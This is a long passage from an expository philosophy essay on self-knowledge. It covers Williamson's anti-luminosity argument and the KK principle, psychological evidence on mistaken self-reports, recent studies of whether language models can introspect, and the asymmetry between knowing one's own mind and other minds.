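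The argument doesn't show that other people know her feelings better, either. Ben can watch her shiver, but he has a margin for error too. If his guesses could be off by 15 points, he would know that she felt cold down to 65, while she would know it down to 53. Williamson's argument doesn't determine how large anyone's margin is, so it gives no reason to think that Ben's is smaller than hers.

Nora also doesn't have to give up her belief when she reaches 52. Berker points out that a parallel argument against *justified* belief would fail, because a justified belief can be false. He may be justified in believing that a book is on his desk at home even if a burglar has just taken it. Nora's belief that she feels cold may likewise be justified right down to 50, and even for a short time afterwards.

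### Whether the argument depends on vagueness

Some critics suspect that the argument relies on a trick. *A Remark on Luminosity* compares it with the *sorites*, an ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. A thousand grains make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, so it seems to follow that a heap remains however many grains one removes. The puzzle depends on the vagueness of "heap", and "feels cold" is also vague.

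Williamson replies that his second premise works differently. *Luminous Margins* (Weatherson 2004) explains that the premise goes from what someone knows at one moment to what he feels at the next, so it can't be applied twice in a row without luminosity. In the heap puzzle, each step starts from exactly what the previous step established. Nora's case supports Williamson's reply. It has a sharp boundary at 50, so "feels cold" is no longer vague, and the claim that a person who feels cold always still feels cold a millisecond later is false at the step that crosses the boundary. Williamson's premise is still true at every step, because at 53 Nora stops knowing that she feels cold, well before she stops feeling cold.

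The numbers also work only if Nora's belief can outlast her feeling, which Berker questions. Suppose she stopped believing that she felt cold exactly when she stopped feeling cold. She would then have no false belief during the morning, so her last true belief might well be safe, in which case the second premise would be false at that step. To exclude this, Williamson might add that if Nora believes at one moment that she feels cold, she still believes it a millisecond later. But that really would be the heap puzzle again, because 21.6 million such steps would lead to the conclusion that Nora still believes at noon that she feels cold.

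Srinivasan argues that it is enough for there to be a similar *possible* case in which Nora feels just as she will a millisecond later and believes that she feels cold, even if she doesn't actually go on believing it. Srinivasan thinks that human dispositions guarantee that there is such a case. Someone who sees a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes that it holds a lot of marbles is disposed to believe the same of a jar of 999, even if on some occasion she doesn't. So if Nora's belief ended at exactly the right millisecond, she was lucky, and she could easily have gone on believing falsely that she felt cold.

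Berker had considered a similar premise and rejected it. He argued that applying it repeatedly would show that someone could feel as hot as if she were at the centre of the sun and yet believe that she felt cold. He doubts that such a person is possible. Srinivasan replies that a long chain of similar cases can end in one that is nothing like the first, so this person would tell us little about Nora. Srinivasan can also imagine such a person, perhaps as the victim of prolonged psychological priming, or as someone who distrusts her own inclinations because of her philosophy of mind.

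### If the belief can't outlast the feeling

Berker's more serious objection is that the match between belief and feeling might not be luck. He accepts Williamson's reasoning for the temperature outdoors. If Nora stopped believing that it was below freezing outside at the very instant it stopped being so, that would be luck. But many defenders of luminosity think that, after careful reflection, what a person believes about her feelings must match what she feels. Assuming otherwise would beg the question against them.

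Weatherson describes how belief and feeling could be inseparable. In his example, the state of Mr Davis's brain that constitutes feeling cold is also his belief that he feels cold. The belief ends when the feeling does, so he never holds it falsely, even in borderline cases.

Suppose Mr Davis correctly guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438. He doesn't know it, even though what he believes is true in every possible case, as all arithmetical truths are. Safety must therefore require more than that *what he believes* is true in all similar cases. Weatherson suggests that *his belief* must be true in all of them, where the belief is a particular state of his brain that might have had a different content. Mr Davis is bad at carrying hundreds when he guesses, so the part of his brain that holds "438" could easily have held "338". His guess fails this test, but his belief that he feels cold passes it,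 so that belief could be knowledge.

Weatherson's proposal resembles the acquaintance view, on which a sensation can be part of the belief about it, and he offers a version in which the belief is simply "I feel thus". It is similarly limited. He separates Mr Davis's built-in beliefs from the judgements Mr Davis makes by attending to how he feels, and he allows that Williamson may well be right about those judgements. When Nora tells Ben that she is cold, she is presumably reporting a judgement of that kind. Weatherson also says that it is a wide-open question whether anyone's phenomenal beliefs work like Mr Davis's. (Jenkins (2018), in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, suggests looking elsewhere for something luminous. Even if no mental *states* are luminous, mental events and processes might be.)

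Williamson intends a second version of the argument to work even if belief and feeling are inseparable. It uses degrees of confidence, which don't disappear in a millisecond. Just after Nora stops feeling cold, she is almost as confident that she feels cold as she was just before, even if she no longer quite believes it. This remaining confidence is misplaced, so Williamson infers that her confidence a millisecond earlier wasn't reliable enough for knowledge.

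Berker replies by imagining someone whose confidence that she feels cold falls exactly as the feeling does. On the scale used for Nora, she might be 80 per cent confident when the feeling is at 80 and 51 per cent confident at 51, and stop believing she feels cold at 50, just as it stops being true. Williamson would have to say that just above 50 she doesn't know she feels cold, although Berker thinks her beliefs could hardly be more reliable.

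Srinivasan disagrees, and compares her to Henry, who watches a glass fill with water. His confidence that the glass is at least half full always equals the proportion that is full. When it is a fifth full, he is 20 per cent confident that it is at least half full, though anyone can see that it isn't.

Srinivasan then gives a harder case. Henrietta watches a full glass drain, and she counts as believing something once she is 80 per cent confident of it. Her confidence that the glass is at least half empty stays near zero until just before this is true, then rises sharply, reaching 80 per cent exactly when it becomes true. But when the glass was 49 per cent empty, she was already 79 per cent confident, and if she had been making several decisions that depended on whether it was half empty, she would probably have made some of them as if it were. Srinivasan thinks this counts against saying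 that Henrietta *knows*, a moment later, that the glass is at least half empty.

That is less obvious than it was with the projected rain, because Henrietta never actually believes anything false. Berker's comparison is with a warning light that turns red when a room gets too hot. People are right to rely on such lights, even though no real light changes colour instantaneously. Srinivasan can answer that relying on a light in general is different from relying on it within a thousandth of a degree of its threshold. What would settle this is unclear, so the second version is weaker than the first.

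A defender of luminosity could also say that feeling cold just *is* believing, after reflection, that one feels cold, so there is no separate fact for the belief to match. Srinivasan concedes that the example of the glasses of water would then be irrelevant. But she thinks that people who say this no longer treat self-knowledge as an instance of knowledge in general, and that their remaining disagreement with Williamson may be largely about the word "knowledge".

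### Knowing that one knows

According to the *KK principle*, whoever knows something also knows that she knows it. Jaakko Hintikka defended the principle in 1962 while developing a logic of knowledge, where it is written Kp → KKp (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*). John Cook Wilson, an Oxford professor of logic from 1889 to 1915, had already held that awareness of knowing must be part of knowing.

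The principle requires something close to the luminosity of knowledge, but knowledge has a boundary too. Nora knows that she feels cold from 53 upwards, so at 54 she knows it. At 52 she would not have known it, but she could easily have thought that she did. At 54, then, she is not in a position to know that she knows. If the margin is 3 points again, she knows that she knows only from 56, and knows that she knows that she knows only from 59. At dawn, when she is at 90, she can have 13 layers of knowledge but not 14, because the fourteenth would require a level of 92. The margin need not be the same for every layer, but as long as it never shrinks towards zero, the number of layers must be finite. This matters for common knowledge, which requires infinitely many layers.

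Williamson has a separate argument against KK, in which Mr Magoo is looking at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. Magoo knows that he can't judge its height to the inch. So he knows that if the tree were 1 inch tall, he would not know that it wasn't 0 inches tall. But he does know that it isn't 0 inches tall, and by KK he knows that he knows this. He can therefore deduce that it isn't 1 inch tall. By the same reasoning it isn't 2 inches tall, and after 666 deductions he "knows" that it isn't 666 inches tall, which is false.

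Williamson blames KK, but the argument has other premises one could give up. One is that Magoo comes to know whatever he correctly deduces from what he knows. Another is that the limits of his eyesight apply to everything he knows about the tree, though they might apply only to what he learns by looking. *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) argues that the key premise is ambiguous and, once properly stated, doesn't support the case against KK. *Inexact knowledge 2.0* (Dutant and Rosenkranz 2019) raises a different objection, that the standard models of inexact knowledge leave little or no room for people's ability to sometimes pinpoint exact claims they don't know.

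The case against KK doesn't depend entirely on Magoo. Weatherson, who defends the luminosity of feeling cold, accepts Williamson's argument for knowledge. A brain state might be both a feeling of cold and a belief about that feeling, but it is much less plausible that knowing where to buy the best Guinness is also a belief that one knows it. He concludes that someone can know where to buy it without knowing that she knows.

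If KK is false, someone can know something while doubting whether they know it. Suppose Ben asks Nora, when she is at 54, whether she knows that she feels cold or only thinks so. She might honestly answer that she can't tell, and he would be wrong to conclude from this that she doesn't know she feels cold.

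## How often reports about oneself turn out wrong

Nobody can give a single error rate for what people say about their own minds, because researchers have a good way to check reports about some mental states and almost no way to check reports about others. If studies find more errors about motives than about feelings, part of the reason may be that errors about motives are easier to detect.

### Why people did what they did

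Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. They accepted that people know the results of those processes. Someone asked for her mother's maiden name answers at once, but if asked how she found the answer, she can only say that it came to her. Yet people readily answer questions like "Why did you take that job?", and Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know where those answers come from.

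Much of their evidence came from experiments that others had run for different purposes. In one, Philip Zimbardo and colleagues gave people electric shocks during a learning task and then asked them to go through it again. They told some people that the research was very important and gave others little reason beyond the experimenter's curiosity. According to the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, people who do something unpleasant for a poor reason tend to persuade themselves that it isn't so bad. As the theory predicts, the people given a poor reason learned faster the second time and their skin reacted less to the shocks, but they did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful than the others did.

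In another experiment, by Valins and Ray, people who were afraid of snakes heard a sound they took for their own heartbeat. It sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock and stayed steady when they saw pictures of snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but didn't think they were heartbeats. They had apparently concluded that snakes didn't frighten them much, but they didn't say so when an experimenter asked how frightened they were.

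Nisbett and Wilson collected 31 experiments of this kind that measured both behaviour and self-reports at about the same time. In 21 of them, the manipulation made no significant difference to what people said about their feelings or motives. In six others, it affected behaviour more reliably than reports. The remaining four did not fit this pattern. Nisbett and Wilson also asked the researchers how closely reports and behaviour matched. Only three replied that they still had the data, and in all three cases the correlation was close to zero.

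This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a rating scale may be too blunt to register a change that a skin measurement picks up, and failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that there is none. A 1970 experiment by Bem and McConnell avoids this problem, because the change did show up in what people said. Participants wrote essays against their own views, believing that they had freely chosen to do so, and their opinions shifted towards the position they had argued for. They knew their new opinions but didn't know that they had changed their minds. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said that their views had been the same all along, whereas a control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately.

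In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known demonstration, shoppers chose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. According to the forum post *The limits of introspection*, they picked the rightmost pair four times as often as the leftmost. They explained their choices by the qualities of the fabric, and none mentioned position. When the experimenters suggested that position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

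The shoppers as a group were wrong about this, but it is harder to say which individuals were, since some would have chosen the right-hand pair even if it had been placed elsewhere. A shopper who worked from left to right might also have felt that the last pair was the softest. She would then have been right that she chose it for its softness, and only unaware of why it seemed soft.

If people knew their reasons by looking inward, outsiders should be worse at naming them. To test this, Nisbett and Wilson described some of the experiments to outsiders and asked what would have influenced them. The outsiders gave much the same answers as the subjects. In a study by Nisbett and Bellows, subjects rated a job applicant after reading a file in which the experimenters varied details such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee. Subjects were mostly wrong about which details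 had influenced them, and outsiders were wrong in the same ways, but both groups did well at identifying what affected ratings of her intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups rely on common theories about what causes what. Such theories give the right answer when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* criticized this argument in 1981. It calls their review of earlier research selective and incomplete, and objects to treating similar answers as evidence that subjects lack access. Subjects and outsiders would also agree if the subjects knew their reasons and the outsiders guessed well, so agreement counts against introspection only where both groups are wrong. The article also blames *demand characteristics*, features of an experiment that lead subjects to say what they think the experimenter expects. A shopper might deny that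 position influenced her because admitting it would sound silly. Other critics argued that the job-applicant study had used unsuitable statistics. They reanalysed it and found clear evidence that subjects had some access to their reasons.

In his 2002 book *Strangers to Ourselves*, Wilson withdrew part of the 1977 article's claim. He accepted that people have privileged access to the causes of responses they produce by conscious thought. If Nora compares train and bus fares and takes the bus because it is cheaper, she can know that this is why. Wilson still held that when unconscious processes cause a response, people have to infer the cause much as an observer would.

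We don't know how often everyday choices are like Nora's choice of the bus, and we can't find out from these experiments. The psychologists chose influences that people were likely to miss, so the error rates they found don't apply to reasons in general.

### What they chose

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden found that people can be wrong about what they chose, not only about why they chose it. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment in detail. The Swedish team showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed over a photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. In three of those six, the experimenter had used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

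People noticed the swap immediately in only 13 per cent of the swapped trials, and in 26 per cent when every later sign of detection was included. In the other trials, they explained a choice they had not made. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. They detected 36 per cent of swaps when they could take as long as they liked to choose, compared with 20 per cent when they had two or five seconds. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call this effect *choice blindness* and present it as a way of continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work. In the team's second experiment, 80 people detected 27.5 per cent of swaps.

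Some accounts give a lower detection rate for the first experiment, about 20 per cent. People who catch one swap start looking for others, so the team calculated this rate after discarding every trial that followed a person's first detection. The correction can leave fewer trials from people who catch swaps, so the 20 per cent is not the share of people who can catch one. Suppose three people each receive three swapped photographs, and one catches all three while the others catch none. The raw rate is three in nine, or 33 per cent. The corrected rate is one in seven, or 14 per cent, because the person who caught the swaps now counts once and the others still count three times each.

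The team also compared people's explanations of real choices with their explanations of swapped ones, and found no significant difference in how certain, specific or emotional they were. From this they inferred that even when nothing has been swapped, people describe what they believe they did, not how they actually chose. But sincere explanations may sound alike whether they are right or mistaken. The similarity shows that a listener can't pick out invented explanations by their style, but it doesn't show how many explanations of real choices are invented.

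Some people may also have changed their preference when they saw the swapped photograph. If a man comes to like the face in his hand because he thinks he picked it, he is right about what he now prefers and wrong only about what he preferred a few seconds ago. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, found that the reversals carry over to later choices. This makes choice blindness look more like a failure to notice that one's attitudes have changed, as in Bem and McConnell's experiment, than a failure to know one's present attitudes.

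Some people may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues report evidence of this from people's pupil size and behaviour in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. But politeness can't explain everything, since Vogel reports in a Lund University thesis that people still miss false feedback after being told to look for it.

Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the photographs from the second Swedish study and no time limit. For two of each person's three swaps, they asked for reasons in the ordinary way and got results similar to the original ones. For the third, they returned the photograph face down and interviewed the person before she could look at it. The interviewer asked what she had been seeing, hearing and feeling as she chose, and brought her back to that moment if she drifted into general explanations. The interviewer also watched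 for signs that she was reliving the moment, such as slower speech and an unfocused gaze. After these interviews, people detected the swap 80 per cent of the time.

Petitmengin and colleagues agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but conclude that people can become aware of it with expert help. Their result supports a narrower claim, because catching the swap requires remembering the face, and people who have just spent time recalling a choice are likely to remember the face better. We can't tell from the photograph whether they also correctly described how they chose it.

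### What they are experiencing now

Schwitzgebel thinks people often get reports of their present experience wrong too, even though these reports don't depend on remembering a choice or working out its cause. He bases this on informal questioning and on exercises readers can try, not on a measured error rate.

His most concrete example is vision. The eye picks up fine detail only within the central one or two degrees of the visual field, an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Daniel Dennett suggested testing this by staring at a point straight ahead while slowly moving a playing card, held at arm's length, from just out of view towards the centre. Most people are surprised at how close to the centre the card must come before they can tell a jack from a queen.

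As Schwitzgebel acknowledges, this shows only that people overestimate what they can see. Their visual *experience* might still be sharp all over, since memory and expectation could fill in what the eye misses. But he argues that it would seem sharp even if it weren't. When people wonder whether the stapler on their desk looks clear, they glance at it, and then it does. They do the same with the pen and conclude that both are clear at once. This would explain why people change their minds once they attend to things they aren't looking at.

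In 2002, a seminar for professional philosophers of mind in Santa Cruz, California, spent a week on topics that included whether thinking has a distinctive feel beyond the images, inner speech and emotions that accompany it. In a poll at the end, 17 participants said that it does and 8 said that it does not. If their minds were basically alike, the disagreement alone means that at least 8 of the 25, or 32 per cent, were wrong about something they had been experiencing all week.

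Schwitzgebel thinks it unlikely that the philosophers disagreed because their experience differed. Human beings usually vary within a common design. Some feet are bony and others fat, for example, but they all have bones inside and skin outside. People who disagree about the feel of thought also show no matching difference in behaviour. He doubts that the philosophers meant different things by the question, but this is hard to exclude, since many of them presumably had theories about the answer before they arrived.

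Schwitzgebel's example for emotion is his wife remarking that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely tries to find out whether he is, and decides that he isn't. He believes he is usually wrong on these occasions, and that his wife reads his face better than he introspects. Someone could reply that his anger was only a disposition to snap at people, and that he didn't yet feel it. Schwitzgebel finds it implausible that this is true every time, but he has no independent measurement of what he was feeling.

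He allows that some reports are hard to get wrong, such as reports of being in severe pain or of seeing bright red while looking straight at a red object in good light. He objects that judging introspection only by such cases biases the result in its favor. Judging it only by the hard questions he selects would also be unfair. His examples make it likely that people often make mistakes when they describe the general structure of their present experience, but they provide little evidence about reports like "my tooth hurts".

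Smithies, in *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, accepts for the sake of argument that introspection is as unreliable as Schwitzgebel says, but denies that this does much damage to Descartes's picture of the mind. He distinguishes brute errors from basing errors. In a *brute error*, a person responds properly to misleading evidence, as when someone who knows nothing of refraction sees a straight stick in water and believes it is bent. In a *basing error*, a person has good evidence but her belief doesn't properly reflect it. Smithies holds that perception is open to both kinds of error, but introspection only to basing errors.

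His reason is that an experience is itself the evidence that one is having it, so a person has introspective justification to believe that she is having an experience if and only if she is having it. Someone who feels an ice cube and believes she is being burned has justification to believe that she feels cold, but she doesn't use it. Her mistake doesn't come from a misleading appearance of the cold, unlike the mistake of someone who believes a straight stick is bent because it looks bent in water.

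People disagree about whether they constantly feel their feet in their shoes, even when they aren't paying attention to them, and neither side seems better informed. Smithies's view has the odd consequence that whichever side is right has the better justification, although nobody may be able to tell which side that is. He replies that people with limited abilities may still do best, by ordinary standards, to suspend judgement. He also concedes that the difference between introspection and perception has no obvious basis if justification depends on how reliably a person forms beliefs, as *reliabilism* holds.

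If Smithies is right, a good part of the Cartesian picture survives, but as a claim about what people would be justified in believing. This doesn't make their reports more accurate. If Schwitzgebel says he isn't angry, knowing that he has perfect evidence about his anger and may be failing to use it does little to help us decide whether to believe him.

### What they know

Errors about one's own knowledge and abilities are much easier to measure. In 2014 Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses, each pooling many studies that compared people's ratings of their own abilities with their performance. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If ratings and scores both follow a bell curve, then when two people rate themselves differently, the one with the higher rating is better about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by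 chance. Ratings were more accurate for specific skills and for tasks that were familiar, simple or objectively scored.

A correlation doesn't show whether people overestimate themselves. If every student in a class expected exactly ten marks more than she got, the correlation between expected and actual marks would be perfect even though every student had overestimated her mark. A low correlation can also come from a poor test, since nobody can accurately predict a score that depends largely on luck.

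In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning studied overestimation using tests of humour, grammar and logic. On average, people in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile, better than only 12 per cent of participants, but placed themselves at the 62nd. Part of this gap is a statistical effect. A group selected for low scores will include people who had bad luck on the test, and someone near the bottom of a scale has far more room to guess too high than too low. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from poor insight.

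Asher Koriat argued in 1997 that when people predict how well they will remember something, they rely on cues such as familiarity and don't inspect the memory itself. A student who has read a chapter three times may find every sentence familiar, conclude that she knows the chapter, and then be unable to reproduce any of it in the exam. Her only mistake is to take a real feeling of familiarity as a sign that she will be able to recall the chapter.

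### Checking introspection from outside

Scientists usually check a new instrument against one they already trust. Alvin Goldman asked how anyone could calibrate introspection this way. Other measures of conscious experience themselves depend on introspective reports. A pattern in a brain scan counts as a sign of pain because it appeared in people who said they were in pain, so if a scan and a report later conflict, it isn't obvious which one is wrong.

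Goldman replied that memory and perception have the same problem. Nobody can check memory in general without relying on memory, or perception without perceiving something, and few people conclude that they should distrust both. To justify trusting introspection, it may be enough that introspective reports are reasonably consistent with one another and that no good evidence shows them to be unreliable. Schwitzgebel would answer that there is such evidence, at least for some subjects.

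Researchers can check only some of what people report about their own minds. They can swap a photograph to test whether someone remembers which face she preferred, but they can't test whether she preferred it for the smile. They can measure how well she identifies a card at the edge of her vision, but not how blurred that edge looks to her. Her accuracy on the reports they can check is a good reason to trust the others only if she arrives at both kinds in the same way. Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests that she may not, because she may introspect the result of a decision and guess at its cause.

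Schwitzgebel suspects that people are so sure of what they say about their experience because nobody ever shows them that they are mistaken. A student who overrates her knowledge will eventually learn this from an exam, but someone who has always described the edges of her visual field wrongly may never find out.

### Reports by language models

Researchers can test a language model's self-reports by setting an internal state themselves and seeing whether the model reports it. Without such a test, a self-description can be plausible but wrong, because models learn from text in which people describe their own minds. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) had Google's Gemini write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means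 of doing.

Comșa and Shanahan were more impressed by a model's reports of its *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Gemini sometimes judged correctly from its own output whether its temperature was high or low. They counted this as a minimal form of introspection because the setting had helped to cause the report.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues replied that a patient who learns that he has a fever by reading a thermometer isn't introspecting. They require privileged access, meaning that a model must report on its own state more reliably than an outsider could with no more computation. To test this, they had four models from OpenAI and Google write sentences and judge whether their own temperature setting was high or low, then gave the same prompts and sentences to the other models. The models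 were no better at judging themselves than at judging one another, and no more accurate than chance. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model could, but only after special training.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model could detect changes to its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. He recorded the activations that went with a particular word, subtracted the average for other words, and added the resulting pattern while the model answered a question about whether it detected an "injected thought". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best settings.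 A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own output. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, and the injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the setup, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

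A model could pass most of this test just by detecting that *something* is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, for instance by telling it that it was obsessed with that concept. They couldn't run the experiment on Claude, but two other models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern. Both also frequently reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. When Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Passing the original test is therefore not enough to prove that these models can introspect, though the results don't show that they can't.

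Later work in 2026 has not settled the question. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) notes that the effect persists when researchers remove the injected pattern before asking for a report. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) interprets its own injection experiments as evidence that models process information about their internal states before they answer, a more favourable reading than Singh and colleagues would give. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models could *control* an internal state that no outsider could infer from the text, and found only small and inconsistent effects. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) takes no position on whether models have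 such access without extra training, and proposes a test much like Song's, which would train a second model to predict the first one's answers.

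## Whether the same limits apply to knowledge of other minds

Ben was wrong about which job Nora wanted, but he never doubted that she wanted something. Only doubt about whether there is any mind behind her behaviour would call that into question. Anita Avramides calls this thick doubt and distinguishes it from thin doubt, which people deal with every day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* relates the two to stages of Descartes's doubt about the outside world. Thin doubt is like his observation that the senses sometimes deceive. Thick doubt needs something like his demon, who might have replaced everyone else with automata that move just as people do. Thick doubt leads to *solipsism*, the possibility that one is alone in the universe.

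Modelling another person's beliefs doesn't depend on answering the thin doubt, which is the doubt about whether that person has a mind at all. Proof that Nora has a mind would bring Ben no closer to knowing what she wants, and he doesn't seem to need it before he starts. Fred Dretske, Alvin Goldman and Robert Nozick are *externalists*, which means roughly that they count a true belief as knowledge if it has the right connection to the facts, even if the believer can't answer a radical sceptic. On their view, Ben can know that Nora is angry without being able to show that she isn't an automaton. If she were one, he would be wrong to attribute any belief to her, even if he predicted all her movements correctly. But that possibility counts equally against every attribution, so it gives him no reason to prefer one to another.

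Asking whether people ever know what others think is also different from asking how they know it. J. L. Austin began a 1946 discussion of other minds with the second question, using anger as his example. Gomes, in *Scepticism About Other Minds*, separates two problems along similar lines. The *problem of error* is that one might be mistaken about another person, as one might about almost anything. The *problem of sources* is to say where knowledge of another mind could come from in the first place. Gomes finds the second more interesting, and *Duddington and Our Awareness of Others Minds* (2025) agrees that it is the more troubling of the two. Anyone who models another person's beliefs needs a source, because otherwise she is only guessing, and how often she goes wrong will depend on which source she uses. (Dan Zahavi adds the question of *why* people think and feel as they do, which is probably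 harder still, given how badly people explain their own choices.)

### The argument from asymmetry

The usual reason for thinking that other minds are harder to know is a contrast with one's own. The argument has three premises:

1. A person knows her own mental states directly.
2. She knows other people's mental states only indirectly, through their behaviour.
3. What she knows indirectly is less secure than what she knows directly.

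If all three are true, she knows other minds less securely than her own.

An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* says, more cautiously, that people *sometimes* know directly that they are in a mental state but *never* know directly that someone else is in one. Even a telepath who felt Nora's headache would know directly only that there was a pain, and would still have to work out that it was Nora's. A. J. Ayer wrote that "in this respect telepathy is no better than the telephone". He also contrasted other minds with the past, since someone alive today could have been born early enough to watch the Battle of Hastings, but Ben could not have been Nora.

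Philosophers often treat the first premise as too obvious to need an argument. Boghossian's example is someone who thinks "Even lousy composers sometimes write great arias" and immediately knows that she thought it. Cassam (2015) replies in *What Asymmetry* that this supports much less than the premise claims. The example involves a passing thought, so it doesn't show how people know their standing beliefs and desires. She may also have made an inference without noticing. Knowledge is *psychologically* indirect if the person arrived at it by inference, and *epistemologically* indirect if her justification for it comes partly from her justification for believing something else. Her knowledge could seem immediate and still be epistemologically indirect, because how a belief seems to arise doesn't show where its justification comes from.

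Cassam borrows an example from Krista Lawlor, in which Katherine wonders whether she wants another child. While putting away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance says she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy. She says to herself "I want another child", and the thought feels settled. Cassam considers the knowledge she gains this way indirect in both senses. She has to interpret her evidence, because if the feeling wasn't envy, it may not support her conclusion. Nora's relief when the hospital withdrew its offer was much the same kind of evidence.

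Cassam thinks that even easy self-knowledge is normally indirect. Using Evans's method, Nora finds out whether she believes it is raining by considering whether it is raining. Richard Moran says this works because she can assume that her reflection on the evidence determines what she believes. Cassam points out that she must then be justified in assuming this, so her knowledge of her own belief depends partly on that justification. Matthew Boyle avoids the inference by holding that anyone who believes something already tacitly knows that she believes it. Cassam finds this implausible, since people can have racist or sexist beliefs without realizing it.

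His argument is more convincing for Katherine's desire than for the belief that it's raining. A young child who looks out of the window and says she thinks it's raining has probably never considered how her beliefs relate to her reasons. If she still knows what she thinks, either she is justified in assuming something that has never occurred to her, or she doesn't need the assumption. Cassam says he has no knockdown argument, and he leaves open that people may know their passing thoughts directly. But the first premise does seem false of many desires and attitudes, and these are often what people most want to know about one another. *Knowledge, Belief, and the Asymmetry Thesis* reaches a similar conclusion about belief, finding psychologists who doubt the asymmetry "more nearly right" than most philosophers.

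### Seeing that someone is angry

One objection to the second premise is that people sometimes just *see* what another person feels. John McDowell holds that one can literally perceive in someone's face that he is in pain. This doesn't require seeing the pain itself. Dretske pointed out that one can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing its heat. In the same way, Sally can see that Tom is angry without seeing his anger. Dretske's condition for this is that Tom would not look angry to Sally in the circumstances unless he was angry. Tom's wife may meet this condition when a stranger doesn't.

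Neither philosopher thinks this makes observers infallible. According to McDowell, when someone is really expressing pain, an observer's experience can give her knowledge that he is in pain. When he is pretending, her experience only seems to give her that knowledge, and she has no infallible way to tell the two situations apart. On this view, Ben could learn about Nora through perception and still not know how often he misreads her.

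Cassam accepts that people may be able to see what others think, but denies that this makes their knowledge direct. In his example, Marvin has gone to conferences with Maria for years and recognizes the incredulous look she gets when she disagrees with a speaker. When she has that look during a talk, he can see that she thinks the speaker is mistaken. But the look justifies his belief only if he is also justified in believing that disagreement caused it, rather than, say, indigestion. Cassam compares this to seeing from the bubbling surface of food in the oven that it is cooked, which involves both seeing and inferring.

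People usually find out what others believe by talking to them. If Maria says that Napoleon was born in Corsica, Marvin can infer that she believes it, as long as he is entitled to rule out a slip of the tongue or an attempt to mislead him.

Cassam therefore keeps the second premise and rejects the first. He concludes that people normally know both their own standing attitudes and other people's indirectly, but from different evidence. Katherine can draw on memories and pangs that only she has. To find out whether her best friend wants another child, she may have to go by what the friend says and does.

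### Why indirect knowledge can be more reliable

Even if the first two premises were true, the conclusion would still depend on the third. The earlier encyclopedia entry notes that someone who lacks direct knowledge of something may still know it, and may even have the best kind of knowledge of it. A nurse can feel directly how hot her own forehead is and can learn a patient's temperature only by reading a thermometer, but the thermometer reading is more accurate than the feeling.

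An example with invented numbers shows where the third premise goes wrong. Suppose Nora judges directly whether she is jealous and is right 80 per cent of the time. Ben first reads her expression and then infers from it whether she is jealous, and he gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. If a mistake at either step always spoils his conclusion, he is right about 90 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95), more often than Nora.

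An extra step does add a chance of error, so Ben would do better if he could skip one of his. But Nora uses a different method with its own error rate, and if she were right 99 per cent of the time, she would easily beat him. To find out which of them is more reliable on a given question, we have to measure how often each is right.

### From one's own case to another's

Philosophers have proposed several other ways people might learn about others' mental states from their behaviour. The oldest is *analogy*. John Stuart Mill argued in 1865 that since other people have bodies like his and show the outward signs that he knew feelings caused in his own case, they have feelings too.

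The first of three standard objections is that nobody can check the conclusion. Someone who infers fire from smoke can go and look, but it is logically impossible for Mill to observe another person's feelings as that person's. Defenders answer that scientists also accept hypotheses they can't check directly, and that being able to collect more evidence tomorrow would not make today's evidence any stronger. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson add that if nobody can directly verify the conclusion, nobody can directly refute it either, and they think these two facts cancel out.

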